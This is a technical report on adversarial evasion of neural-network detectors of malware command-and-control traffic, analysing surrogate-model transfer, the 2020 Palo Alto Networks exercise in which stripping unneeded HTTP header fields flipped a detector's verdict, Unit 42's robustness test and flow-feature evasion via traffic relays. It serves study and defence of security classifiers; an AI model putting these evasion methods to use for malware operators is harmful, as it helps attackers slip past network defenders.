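# Surrogate-model evasion of neural-network detectors for malware command-and-control traffic

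## How neural networks detect command-and-control traffic, and how a surrogate attack works

Command-and-control (C2) traffic is the exchange of messages between malware on an infected machine and its operator's server. Much of it consists of web requests, and security vendors have trained neural networks to distinguish these from ordinary requests. Every such network makes errors, and an attacker can look for them by altering a malicious request until the detector classifies it as benign. An attacker who has no copy of the detector can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and search for errors there, in the hope that the real detector shares them. Researchers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks reported in 2020 that they had evaded a C2 detector with altered requests after training a surrogate model. Whether such an attack would work against a detector in use depends on how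 the detector works and what the attacker can change and observe.

### Why signatures miss new variants

Gardiner and Nagaraja, in *On the security of machine learning in malware C&C detection*, describe how malware that has infected a machine connects back to its operator, who can then type commands, install more modules, copy out data or order the machine to attack others. Some malware connects to one or a few servers, and some distributes control across a peer-to-peer network. Defenders look for this command-and-control channel because preventing infection often fails, even at organisations that take security seriously. They usually look at the network gateway, where one sensor can monitor every machine behind it.

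Web requests suit the operator because web protocols are common in most networks, so malicious messages blend in, and because the protocols have many fields that can hold concealed data, according to *Application Layer Protocol* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry lists hundreds of malware families and campaigns as examples, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity system, in which the BlackEnergy malware reached its servers through HTTP requests.

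The traditional way to catch command-and-control traffic is with a signature, a fixed pattern that analysts extract from known samples and a filter then searches for. Signatures work well on traffic that analysts have already seen. One system in Gardiner and Nagaraja's survey detected close to 95% of malicious traffic with almost no false alarms. They become unreliable when the pattern changes or when no stable pattern exists. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, gives examples of both. Requests from Emotet, a malware family that began with bank fraud, contain a path of apparently random characters, a generic browser description and a bare numerical address, none of which would make a reliable signature. Requests from the older Sality family contain a recognisable file name, but the operator can rename the file. In a later post, Unit 42 describes an attack framework whose users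 can restyle its traffic at will, so that even a signature for a whole request misses traffic from a different configuration.

A trained classifier weighs many patterns instead of matching a single one. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels on a large set of requests, each marked "malicious" or "benign". The classifier can then detect a new variant that no analyst has seen, if it shares enough with the old ones. The advantage over signatures is one of degree. Gardiner and Nagaraja point out that classifiers also depend on future traffic resembling past traffic, and that they need retraining as malware changes.

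### What an HTTP request header contains

HTTP is the protocol by which browsers and other programs ask web servers for things, and in its widely used version 1.1 a request is readable text. A harmless invented example looks like this:

```
GET /news?page=2 HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.org
User-Agent: ExampleBrowser/5.0
Accept-Language: en
```

The opening line gives the method (here, a request to fetch something), the address on the server and the protocol version. Each line below it gives a named field and its value, here the server's name, the client's description of itself and the preferred language. An empty line ends the header, and a body with further data may follow. The standard uses "header" only for the named fields, but these detectors also take in the opening line, so "HTTP request header" in this report covers both.

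*RFC 9112*, the standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, specifies the grammar of these lines but leaves most of the content to the sender. A server must reject a version 1.1 request that lacks a Host field or has two, but the standard sets no limit on the length of the opening line. Malware writers can therefore vary their requests widely, as long as each request still reaches the right server and delivers its message.

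Descriptions of the 2020 exercise use "packet headers" to mean HTTP headers. In networking, the phrase usually refers to the TCP/IP header, a block of binary fields that routes each packet and keeps packets in order. The entry that keithmanville (2020), in *added palo alto case-studies*, contributed to a public collection of attacks on machine learning uses the phrase "HTTP packet headers", and the samples that Unit 42 prints under that name in its own post are plainly HTTP text.

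Where a detector can work depends on which data it reads. Anyone who carries the traffic can read its TCP/IP headers. HTTP text is readable only if the malware sent it unencrypted or the organisation decrypts web traffic for inspection. Many of the malware families in MITRE ATT&CK's list use HTTPS, the encrypted form. Without decryption, a detector can use only the sizes, timing and routing of packets, which gives it different weak points from one that reads HTTP text.

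### From characters to a score

The best-documented design is *URLNet* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2018), a neural network that classifies web addresses. It is old by machine-learning standards and does not classify whole headers, but Palo Alto Networks researchers based the model they built in 2020 on the paper, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

A neural network computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted. URLNet cuts or pads each address to 200 characters and replaces every character with a vector, a list of 32 numbers. This turns the address into a grid of 200 by 32 numbers. There are 96 different vectors, including one for rare characters and one for padding. They start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

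Over this grid the network runs convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter along the text and computes one number at each position. For a filter with weights W and a constant b, covering h characters at a time, the number at position i is

c_i = f(W ⊗ x_i…x_(i+h−1) + b)

where x_i to x_(i+h−1) are the vectors of the h characters under the filter, ⊗ multiplies them with the weights and adds up the products, and f is a simple non-linear function. A filter whose weights match some short string of characters gives a high number wherever that string, or one like it, occurs. URLNet has 256 filters for each of four widths, from three to six characters. A pooling step then keeps the strongest responses and drops the rest.

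A parallel branch does the same with words, which it obtains by splitting the address at special characters such as slashes and dots. Le and colleagues also treat the special characters as words, since they carry a good deal of information. More than 90% of the distinct words in their training data occurred exactly once, too seldom for the network to learn anything about them. They therefore added to each word's vector another vector computed from its characters, so that even a word the network has never met gets a usable representation. Four more layers then turn the combined outputs of both branches into a single number.

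In URLNet's formal description, this number is a score whose sign gives the class: positive for malicious, negative for benign. Many detectors convert the score s into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and treat the result as a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 4.6 becomes about 99%. Unit 42's C2 detector compares a probability of this kind with a threshold that its developers fixed beforehand, and classifies the session as malicious if the probability is high enough.

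### Thresholds and base rates

Lowering the detection threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms. Le and colleagues measured this tradeoff for URLNet on 10 million test addresses. URLNet detected 98.6% of malicious addresses at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 90.8% at 1%, 82.5% at 0.1%, and 71.6% at 0.01%.

An attack success rate is the share of altered malicious samples that the detector classifies as benign. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, URLNet misses 28% of unaltered malicious URLs. An attack success rate of 30% against such a detector would therefore be little evidence that the alterations work, unless the experimenters had first excluded the samples that the detector missed before alteration.

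One might ask why anybody would run a detector at so strict a setting. The answer lies in how rare malicious traffic is. Take a network with 10 million web sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of benign ones. It will catch 99 of the 100. It will also flag 0.01% of 9,999,900 benign sessions, which is about 1,000. An analyst who goes through the day's 1,099 alarms will find that 9% of them are real. This share is the detector's precision. In general, with detection rate d, false positive rate f and malicious share m,

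precision = d·m / (d·m + f·(1 − m))

and when m is tiny the false alarms dominate, however good d may be. To bring precision up to one half in this example, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of ten.

If 1% of the same 10 million sessions were malicious, the same detector would produce 99,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, a precision of 99%. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the detector. Unit 42 reports a false positive rate below 0.02% and a precision above 98% over more than four months of testing. At those limits, a detection rate of about 99% would mean that roughly one session in a hundred was malicious. Some test streams may well contain that much malicious traffic, but it would be a very high share for a company's ordinary traffic. Gardiner and Nagaraja note that in a targeted attack the C2 messages may be a minute fraction of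 the total.

A detector's output probability needs the same caution. Unit 42 trained its model on about 36 million benign and 24 million malicious sessions, so 40% of the training data was malicious. If an output of 99% is accurate for that mixture, then by Bayes' rule the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.15% in a network where one session in 100,000 is malicious. "Detected with 99% confidence" therefore describes where an input lies relative to the training data, and does not give the odds that a particular alarm in a particular network is real.

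Error rates measured on one collection of traffic may not hold on another. Gardiner and Nagaraja cite a test of classifiers for malicious domains in which the error rate rose from a few per cent to 44% when the test data came from different sources than the training data.

### Evasion as a search under constraints

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as the modification of inputs to a model already in service, so that its predictions change to what the attacker wants. The model itself stays as it was. (Attacks that corrupt the training data go by the name of poisoning and are a separate subject.)

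For a C2 detector the definition becomes a problem of constrained optimisation. Let x be a malicious request, F(x) the detector's score, and t the threshold at or above which it flags a request. Let A(x) be the set of all altered versions of x that remain valid requests and still do the malware's job. The attacker wants

a version x′ in A(x) for which F(x′) < t

and can search for it by making F(x′) as small as possible without leaving A(x). In research on images, the usual constraint is that x′ must differ from x so little that a person would not notice. Nobody inspects C2 requests by eye in that way, so resemblance counts for little here. What takes its place is function, and how tightly function limits the changes in real traffic is a matter for experiment.

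The formula also shows why a detector can be robust to ordinary variation and still be open to attack. Unit 42 altered the file name in a Sality request and found that its model still flagged the request with 99.9% confidence, which is an advantage over a signature on the file name. But Unit 42 chose the alteration without using the model's weights. An attacker needs only one alteration in A(x) that evades the model, and testing an arbitrary one tells us little about whether such an alteration exists.

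### Surrogates and transfer

Minimising F requires some knowledge of F, which the maker of a commercial detector does not publish, so the attacker uses a surrogate. Gardiner and Nagaraja define a surrogate as a copy of the learner that the adversary makes to test attacks before using them on the real target. The copy can be poor because the attacker may have to guess the training data or the type of model. The attacker finds an altered input that the surrogate classifies as benign, then presents it to the target model, which is the detector to be evaded. If the target model also classifies it as benign, the attack has transferred.

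An invented example shows why this works only sometimes. Suppose both models compute a score from two abstract, non-negative features, a and b, and flag anything that scores 10 or more. The surrogate's score is 3a + b, and the target's is a + 3b.

| Input | a | b | Surrogate score | Target score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malicious input | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | Both models flag it |
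| Altered input P | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | Both models pass it |
| Altered input Q | 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 | Only the surrogate passes it |

The two models agree exactly on the original, and they could agree on thousands of other samples as long as a and b tended to rise and fall together. That doesn't show whether they would agree on inputs in which only one feature has changed. Input Q changes only a, which the surrogate weights three times as heavily as the target does. The surrogate's score falls by nine points, but the target's falls by three, which is not enough to evade it. Models with quite different weights can be similarly accurate on unaltered traffic. This is the main weakness of any argument that what evades the surrogate will evade the target because the two perform alike.

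The more closely the two models' weights point in the same direction, the more of the effect carries over. If the attacker changes the input in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, every 10-point drop on the surrogate lowers the target's score by 6 points. An input altered just enough to fall below the surrogate's threshold, with a score of 9.9, would still score about 12.3 on the target. All 10 points would carry over if the weights were identical, and none would if they were at right angles to each other. Real networks are not linear and have millions of weights, so no such simple ratio exists for them, but the carryover still depends on how much structure the two models share.

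Suppose the malware in the example cannot do its job unless b stays at 4. Input P then drops out of A(x), and since b alone adds 12 points to the target's score, no change to a can bring the score under 10. The attacker can still easily evade the surrogate but cannot evade the target. A detector that bases its decision on features the malware needs to keep in order to work is protected in this way, however much the attacker knows. Suppose instead that b can change, and that the defender has raised the target's threshold from 10 to 14 because of too many false alarms. The original still scores 16 and triggers an alarm, but input Q, at 13, now gets through. The low base rate of malicious traffic pushes thresholds up, which also makes evasion easier.

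Transfer between different kinds of model does occur outside such toy cases. Gardiner and Nagaraja describe a 2014 attack by Šrndić and Laskov on PDFRate, a detector of malicious PDF files that combined many decision trees. The attackers' surrogate was a support vector machine, which separates the classes by a single boundary and is built very differently from decision trees. Altering files to evade the surrogate still lowered their PDFRate scores by 29% to 35%. Whether a lower score results in a benign verdict again depends on the threshold.

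### What the attacker can observe

How much an attacker needs a surrogate depends on their access to the target model. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can compute which changes lower the score without using a surrogate. In the toy example, the attacker would know that b counts three times as much as a. NIST calls this the white-box case and notes that full access is a very strong assumption. Researchers study it mainly to learn how well a system withstands the worst possible adversary.

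With score access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the target's score for each. Input Q would still be detected, but the drop from 16 to 13 would show that the change had helped. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the verdict. Q and the original would both be labelled "malicious", so the attacker would not learn that the score had dropped. Anyone behind a network filter that blocks some connections and allows others has roughly this level of access, though each failed attempt may leave an alarm in the defender's log. With no access, the attacker cannot test inputs on the target in advance, and success depends entirely on the surrogate.

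NIST groups attacks with score access, hard-label access and no access together as black-box attacks, because in each case the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was built. It is better to separate them when judging evidence. If the attacker adjusts an input in response to the target's scores, the experiment does not show that inputs transfer from a surrogate, because the attack may have succeeded by using those scores.

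An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the detector, which NIST calls a gray-box attack. The attacker might know the type of model but not its weights, or might have similar training data and know which features the model uses, a common assumption in security research. In another experiment on PDF files from Gardiner and Nagaraja's survey, conducted by Biggio and colleagues in 2013, attackers with complete knowledge of a neural network got every malicious file past it. When they knew the type of model and its features but had to train a surrogate on their own data, about half the files got past, and that took more alterations per file. An attacker facing a commercial C2 detector would ordinarily start with less knowledge than that, but Gardiner and Nagaraja expect such an attacker to recover some of the missing information by probing the product or taking it apart.

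## What the detector's vendor reported

The public account of the 2020 exercise consists of a three-sentence summary and six steps of at most three sentences each in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The researchers reported that they started with request headers that were classified as malicious with more than 99% confidence, removed some of the fields, and ended with headers that were classified as benign with more than 80% confidence. The following year, Unit 42 published a test of a similar model, also with altered headers, in which the confidence that a session was malicious never fell below 95%. The two accounts are compatible, although they appear to conflict and it takes some arithmetic to see why they don't.

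### Where the account comes from

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released in 2020 with Microsoft and partners such as IBM, Bosch and Nvidia. According to Law, more organisations joined in 2021 and the project took its present name. The case dates from 15 December 2020, when keithmanville added two Palo Alto Networks exercises to the matrix and, in the same change, listed five of the company's researchers as contributors: May Wang, Stefan Achleitner, Yu Fu, Ajaya Neupane and Lei Xu.

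MITRE now files the case as an "exercise", meaning that researchers staged it. The December 2020 wording was less clear about this, because it appeared under the label "Summary of Incident" and called the vendor's own research team "the attackers".

The basic claim is somewhat credible, because a security vendor has little reason to invent a weakness in its own type of product. But MITRE cites no technical report to support it, only the URLNet paper from which the team took its design. AVID's entry on the case repeats MITRE's summary and adds no evidence, so the two databases count as one source.

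### What the team did

The team began with the published literature and identified URLNet as "a representative approach and potential target". MITRE explains elsewhere in ATLAS that companies often train a published architecture on their own data, so an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic surrogate. The record contains no statement that the company's production detector used URLNet's design.

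Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice was a good one. *Deep Learning Pipeline to Detect Malicious Command and Control Traffic* (2023), a patent application for a detector that reads request headers, describes a network with much the same parts as URLNet, plus a component that relates distant parts of the header to each other. The application names Palo Alto Networks' firewalls as examples of suitable products, and the words in its sample request match those in a Sality request that Unit 42 published. It probably describes a model related to the company's detector, but it doesn't identify that model as the one in service.

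The team trained its model on about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious HTTP request headers. The model detected about 99% of malicious headers, on average, at a false positive rate of about 0.01%. At the same false positive rate, URLNet had detected only 71.6% of malicious web addresses. A whole header contains more information than an address, which may account for much of the difference. The test headers may also have come from the same malware families and period as the training headers, which would make the task easier. The record does not describe the test set, so one cannot tell how well the model would detect newer malware.

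The researchers then gave the model headers from known C2 traffic, which it classified as malicious with more than 99% confidence. They removed fields that C2 communication typically does not use, queried the model with the modified headers, and adjusted them until the model no longer flagged them. It classified the final versions as benign with more than 80% confidence.

This change is larger than it looks in percentages. If the two confidences add up to 100%, as they do in the patent application's network, then a header rated benign with 80% confidence is rated malicious with 20%. The odds went from at least 99 to 1 in favour of "malicious" to at least 4 to 1 against, a change by a factor of almost 400. The altered headers would have passed at any threshold above 20%, and a detector with so few false alarms is unlikely to have a lower one.

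Removing text that the malware did not need was enough to reverse the detector's verdict. A network that learns to separate two collections of headers will use any difference between them, including habits of the malware's programmers that play no part in controlling a machine. As in the earlier toy example, the model seems to have given a lot of weight to a feature that an operator could change without losing anything. It is harder to establish which feature that was, and Unit 42 concedes that it may be impossible to determine exactly which part of a header triggers a detection by its model.

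### Which model did the team evade?

MITRE's summary suggests that the team evaded the same model it had trained, in which case this was not a surrogate attack, although people usually cite it as one. In the summary, the researchers write that they built a model similar to their production model in training data and performance, crafted samples, and "queried the model". The only model the summary introduces as available for queries is the one they had just built. If they evaded that model, the surrogate and the target were the same network, and no attack transferred from one model to another. The team would also have had far better access than an outsider, since it could see the model's confidence after every change and could have looked up the weights.

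Other parts of the record point to a separate detector. MITRE calls the trained model a "proxy for the target model", names the target as "Palo Alto Networks malware detection system", and describes the last step as "online evasion" of a "spyware detection model". In a later post, Unit 42 used "online" for AI systems that attackers try to mislead with crafted inputs, which suggests that the detector was in service. If so, headers that the team developed on a surrogate also got past the company's product, which would be a much more serious finding.

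None of these phrases is strong evidence, however. The word "proxy" does not appear in the December 2020 text, which says that the team "trained the model". It appears in MITRE's current version, which assigns every step of a case to a technique from a standard list that includes creating a proxy model. The wording may therefore reflect the classification scheme more than what happened.

The description of the target is no more reliable, as the other exercise from the same change shows. There, the researchers tested a detector of domain names that malware generates automatically to find its server. According to the steps, they used a publicly available model, but MITRE gives the target as Palo Alto Networks' own detection module. Either the researchers also tested the company's module without mentioning it, or the target entry only indicates which company's kind of product the test concerned.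 AVID's entry on the C2 case lists the company's malware detection system as the affected system, but AVID took the case from ATLAS, so its entry doesn't independently confirm the target.

ATLAS also describes attacks that clearly did transfer. Researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get malicious emails past the live system. A group at Berkeley imitated commercial translation services and then reproduced the imitation's errors on the public websites of Google Translate and Systran. Both descriptions mention the copy and the live system separately. The C2 description does not, so the team more likely evaded its own model, although the record doesn't rule out that it evaded the live product. The exercise is good evidence that someone who can query a C2 detector of this design can evade it, but weak evidence that an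 attack on a surrogate would carry over to the product.

The data also make it harder to apply the result to outside attackers. The URLNet paper was public, but the record does not show that the traffic was. MITRE files the data step under a technique for collecting public datasets, but writes only that the team "acquired" the headers. Unit 42's model was also trained on about 60 million headers, which the company's researchers had collected in 2019. The matching total suggests that both sets came from the company's own stock, though neither source confirms it. An outsider would have to find some 27 million labelled malicious headers elsewhere or train a surrogate on less data. In the PDF experiments that Gardiner and Nagaraja describe, attackers who had to train a surrogate on their own data did much worse than attackers with full knowledge.

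### Why there is no attack success rate

MITRE refers to crafted "samples" and "packets" in the plural but does not report how many headers the team tried or what share of them succeeded. The team did avoid the common error of counting samples that the model would have missed anyway, because the model had classified the original headers as malicious with more than 99% confidence.

The researchers reported more detail for the domain-name exercise, which used about 50 million names from 64 malware families. The detector recognised 16 of the families with more than 70% accuracy, and after one small change to each name its detection rate fell below 25% for all 16. These counts are a rough summary, but they show that the weakness was general. No comparable counts are available for the C2 headers, which could all have come from a single malware family with an unusual dependence on the removed text.

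The team also did not report the number of queries. An attack that takes ten attempts threatens even a detector that raises an alarm at each failure, because an operator might accept ten alarms, but one that takes a hundred thousand is practical only against a copy of the detector that the attacker can test in private. The threshold is missing too. This matters less for judging the final headers, which were far on the benign side, than for judging how much effort evasion takes. With a threshold of 99%, an attacker might have needed a much smaller alteration than the team made.

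The altered requests may well have still worked, but MITRE mentions no test in which malware sent one and received a reply. HTTP leaves most fields to the sender, so a request usually remains valid without some of them, and the researchers picked fields that C2 communication typically does not use. A particular operator's server might still check for one of those fields before it answers. The researchers also altered readable text, which is much closer to real traffic than the numbers inside a model.

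### Unit 42's test of a similar model

Unit 42 published its own test without mentioning the exercise. Only the Japanese edition, Unit 42's *AIを使用した悪意のあるC2トラフィックの検出* (2021), is dated; it appeared on 24 May. The model in this test was evidently related to the exercise's model, but not the same. It was trained on about 24 million malicious headers, compared with 27 million for the exercise's model. Its developers set it up to keep the false positive rate below 0.025%, whereas the exercise's model achieved 0.01%.

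The researchers took four sessions, two from Emotet and two from Sality, and altered their headers. For each altered header, they removed one of four parts, replaced the contents of one of those parts, or rearranged the header into one of three new orders. The Sality requests lacked one of the four parts, so this gave 40 altered headers. Before alteration, the model had given the Emotet sessions a 99.72% and 99.79% probability of being malicious, and both Sality sessions 99.99%.

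| Alteration | Altered headers | Lowest score, Emotet | Lowest score, Sality | Scores below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part | 14 | 95.48% | 99.98% | 4 |
| Changing the contents of one part | 14 | 98.60% | 99.85% | 2 |
| Reordering | 12 | 98.27% | 99.90% | 2 |

From these results, Unit 42 concluded that its model does not depend on any single part of the header. This seems right for the four parts it tested. All four replacements in the second Emotet session even raised the score, as did one removal in each Emotet session. The alterations were clearly not designed to fool the model. One removal took out the server's name, which leaves a request that a server must reject, so that test shows how the model behaves but does not represent traffic an operator could send.

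Unit 42 treated all 40 altered headers as detected, but whether the detector would have raised an alarm for each depends on its threshold, which the post does not state. A threshold of 95% would have caught all 40. *Deep Learning Pipeline to Detect Malicious Command and Control Traffic* uses a threshold of 99% in its worked example, and at that setting 8 of the 40 would have passed as benign. All 8 come from the Emotet sessions, which account for 22 of the altered headers. The attack success rate would then be 20% without any attempt at evasion, although 2 of the 8 lack the server's name and would not have worked. The 99% is only an example from a related document, and the tested model may have used a different threshold.

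### How both results can hold

Sality's scores seem immovable mainly because they started so high. Near 100%, a small drop in percentage can be a large drop in odds. Changing one part of the second Sality header lowered its score from 99.99% to 99.85%, which cut the odds from roughly 10,000 to 1 to about 670 to 1, a factor of 15. The largest drop in the first Emotet session, from 99.72% to 96.28%, cut the odds by a similar factor of 14. The strongest effect in the whole test was the removal that took the second Emotet session down to 95.48%, which cut the odds by a factor of about 22.

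The team in the exercise removed several fields, while Unit 42 removed one at a time. Suppose two removals each reduce the odds that a header is malicious by a factor of 20, slightly less than the strongest effect Unit 42 measured, and suppose their effects multiply. A header that started at 99% malicious would stay above 80% after either removal alone. After both, its odds would be 400 times lower and its score just under 20%, which would reverse the verdict and match the exercise's figure of just over 80% benign.

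This only illustrates what could have happened, because effects inside a neural network need not multiply. For Unit 42's own Emotet sessions, multiplying the effects of the two strongest removals gives malicious scores of about 73% and 69%, both still above 50%. An attacker could not use this pair anyway, because one of the two removes the server's name. But the combined effect could be much larger than the product. If a model flags a header whenever it contains either of two suspicious strings, removing one string changes nothing and removing both changes the verdict completely. Such a model would appear perfectly robust in a test that removes one part at a time. In Unit 42's results for Sality, no single removal moved the score by more than 0.01 percentage points, which is consistent with such a model but equally consistent with one that ignores those parts of the header.

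The two teams also altered different material. Unit 42 removed what it called critical information, such as the server's name and the path. The exercise targeted fields that C2 traffic can usually do without, and none of MITRE's examples is among the parts that Unit 42 removed or replaced. A neural network may rely on incidental parts of the traffic as much as on critical ones, because it has no information about which parts the malware needs.

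Unit 42 also chose its alterations beforehand and reported all the results, whereas the team in the exercise kept adjusting until it succeeded, and reported the success. Suppose that one alteration in a hundred evades a model, and that the alterations behave independently. A test of 40 alterations would then find no evasion about two times in three, whereas 500 queries would find at least one more than 99% of the time. Unit 42 later described machine-learning C2 detectors as "particularly vulnerable to evasion attacks", because configurable attack frameworks let an attacker try many versions, and turned to adversarial training.

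Small numbers weaken both results, though in different ways. The exercise does not need a large sample for its main claim, because a single verified evasion proves that a model can be evaded. A claim of robustness, however, covers all untested headers, and Unit 42's 40 headers are variations on only four sessions. If such simple changes could make half of all C2 sessions evade detection, a random sample of four would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of containing none of them. Unit 42's four sessions were also not a random sample, since it had chosen the two families as illustrations.

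Finally, differences between the models may explain part of the contrast. Nobody has published results from running the exercise's altered headers through Unit 42's model, or Unit 42's 40 headers through the exercise's model. Either experiment would have shown how much of the contrast is due to the models and how much to the alterations. The first would also have directly tested transfer between two detectors from the same company.

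### What a precision of 98% implies

Unit 42 had stronger evidence for its model than the four sessions, namely its test of more than four months with a precision above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.02%. How much malicious traffic that test contained follows from the earlier formula for precision. Solved for the malicious share m, with P for the precision and f and d for the false positive and detection rates as before, it becomes

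m / (1 − m) = (f / d) · P / (1 − P)

Unit 42 does not report a detection rate. If it was 99%, as in the exercise, and the false positive rate was close to 0.02%, the right-hand side is (0.0002 / 0.99) × 49, or 0.0099. The earlier estimate that about one session in a hundred was malicious comes from this calculation. That share is a thousand times the one in the base-rate example.

A different detection rate would not close this gap. If the model caught only half of the malicious sessions, the malicious share would have to be even higher, about 1.9%. A precision above 98% would also require a higher share. Only a much lower false positive rate would lower the required share, and "below 0.02%" allows for one. At 0.002%, the share would be about 0.1%. But to reach 98% precision in the example network, the model could raise no more than one false alarm in about five million benign sessions. A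 company with a detector that accurate would be unlikely to have described its false positive rate as below 0.02%.

The test traffic most likely contained an unusually high proportion of malware. Security vendors have access to such traffic. The patent application, for instance, describes a system that runs suspect programs in virtual machines and records the traffic they send. Testing a detector on such traffic is reasonable, and Unit 42's two figures are consistent with each other, but a customer cannot expect the same precision. In the example network, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.02% false positive rate would produce 99 real alarms a day and about 2,000 false ones, a precision of less than 5%.

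The customer could raise the threshold to get rid of the false alarms, but the detector would then miss more malware. The two unaltered Emotet sessions scored 99.72% and 99.79%. If Unit 42's scores are accurate for its training data, the earlier adjustment by Bayes' rule lowers these to probabilities of about 0.5% and 0.7% in the example network. A threshold high enough to restore 98% precision there would probably let both sessions through.

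## Experiments that turn altered features into working traffic

The 2020 exercise and Unit 42's test both altered header text. A detector that cannot read the text has to rely on measurements of the connection, such as the number of packets and the gaps between them. A researcher can change these measurements directly in a file, but an attacker has to send packets that produce them. In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, Novo and Morla (2020) found that their detector missed 95% of malicious connections when every measurement could change freely, and 26% when they changed a single one by editing recorded packets.

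### Why altered measurements may match no real traffic

A flow is the sequence of packets that make up one connection. A flow-based detector classifies a list of numbers computed from those packets, called features. Write z for the packets of a malicious flow, φ(z) for its features, and F for the detector's score, with t as the threshold as before. The attacker needs altered packets z′ for which

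F(φ(z′)) < t

and z′ must belong to A(z), the versions that obey the protocol and still do the malware's job. A feature-space test looks for any list of numbers x′ near φ(z) with F(x′) < t. Nothing in that search guarantees that some z′ in A(z) has those features, or that any packets at all do.

Some impossible values are easy to spot. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of a negative port number, which TCP/IP does not allow. Others show up only when one compares features. In an example from the review *SoK* (2023), an altered flow has a minimum gap between packets of 26 seconds and a maximum gap of 24 seconds. Either value is possible on its own, so a test that checks each feature separately would accept both.

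Even when the desired value is possible, producing it usually changes something else. For example, a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. A feature-space test might lower the average to 300 and leave the two totals alone, which is arithmetically impossible. An attacker who has to keep all the original data could reach an average of 300 by adding ten packets of 100 bytes each. But the flow would then have 20 packets and 6,000 bytes, and a detector that associates many small packets with malware may give it a higher score. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) calls such unintended changes side-effect features and links them to feature-space tests' tendency to overestimate how often real attacks would succeed.

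An operator who does not change the malware's code can only increase a flow's packet and byte counts, because they can add packets but cannot remove those the malware needs.

The altered traffic must also still work. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out four conditions for altering real objects rather than just their features. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must still function, a human analyst must find it believable, and the change must survive any automatic processing before classification. Believability to a human matters little for C2 traffic, but the other conditions apply. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds that a change can delay the traffic, and that this delay must also go unnoticed.

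An attacker's control over a flow depends on the attacker's position. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorts the features of five public datasets by who controls them. The sender directly sets some features, such as the number of bytes sent. The sender can influence others, such as connection rates, only by behaving differently over many flows. The sender has no control over features that depend on the other end of the connection, the network or the monitor. By Li's count, the sender directly controls 30% to 56% of the features, depending on the dataset.

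This division fits an attacker who sends traffic to somebody else's server. A C2 operator also runs the server and can shape its replies, which Li counts as uncontrollable. Li's percentages therefore understate the operator's freedom, although the operator still can't control the network between the two ends.

### Header text needs less translation

φ does very little for a header detector, because the detector's input is the text of the request and an attacker could send an altered header as it is. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that an attacker facing a phishing detector directly controls most features of the address, whereas a flow-based detector uses some features that are functions of others, so unconstrained changes give "records no real flow could generate". The paper does not cover C2 headers, but the same reasoning applies because a web address is a large part of a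 request header.

Even when a detector reads text, altered features can still need translating back into real traffic. An attack that adjusted URLNet's character vectors directly could produce a vector that matches no character. The team in the 2020 exercise avoided this problem by editing the header text directly, but it did not show that the operator's server would accept the edited headers. A feature-space test on flows does not even show that the altered flow could exist.

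Novo and Morla suspected that valid alterations would be harder to produce for detectors that read the raw bytes of packets, because the bytes have to obey more rules. They also suspected that these detectors would be easier to fool, because an attacker can alter more of their inputs. They did not test either idea. HTTP headers are probably among the easier bytes to alter validly, because they have few fixed rules.

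### Novo and Morla's experiment

Novo and Morla took 508 recordings of malware infections, made between 2016 and 2019, from a public website. The recordings contained 20,747 flows encrypted with TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. Novo and Morla labelled 7,672 of these as C2 traffic because the server's security certificate was on a public list of botnet certificates, and treated the rest as normal. For each flow, a measurement program computed 86 features, including packet counts, byte counts and timings.

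They combined all the malicious flows with an equal number of normal ones, trained a neural-network detector on 80% of this set, and tested it on the remaining 20%, or about 1,500 flows of each kind. The detector's accuracy was 95.0%. It missed 2.7% of the malicious flows and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the normal ones.

The attacker in the experiment had full access to the detector, so the results do not show whether an attack built on a surrogate model would transfer to it. "Proxy-based" in the paper's title refers to a traffic relay, a program that forwards the malware's traffic and can alter it on the way, rather than to a surrogate model. Novo and Morla chose a relay because rewriting malware takes a lot of work and a relay can change how a flow looks without changing what the malware does.

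They then altered features of the malicious test flows, each by at most a fixed amount, and varied how many features could change and in which direction. The table shows the share of malicious flows that the detector missed.

| Features that could change | Up or down | Up only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| 27 | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| All 86 | 95.0% | Not reported |

The drop from 95.0% to 58.8% comes from limiting the attack to one feature. If the score were a weighted sum of the features, and each could move by at most δ, the largest possible reduction would be

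δ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₈₆|)

so many small changes add up to a large one. A change to feature k alone contributes only δ·|wₖ|. The real network is not a weighted sum, but the same accumulation occurs in it. Since a single feature was still enough to push the missed share to 58.8%, the detector must have relied on it heavily.

Another reason to distrust the 95.0% is that about half of the 86 features hardly vary in the training data. Changing all of them at once produces flows unlike any the detector was trained on, so its classifications of those flows are close to arbitrary. Many of the flows may also be impossible to send over a real network.

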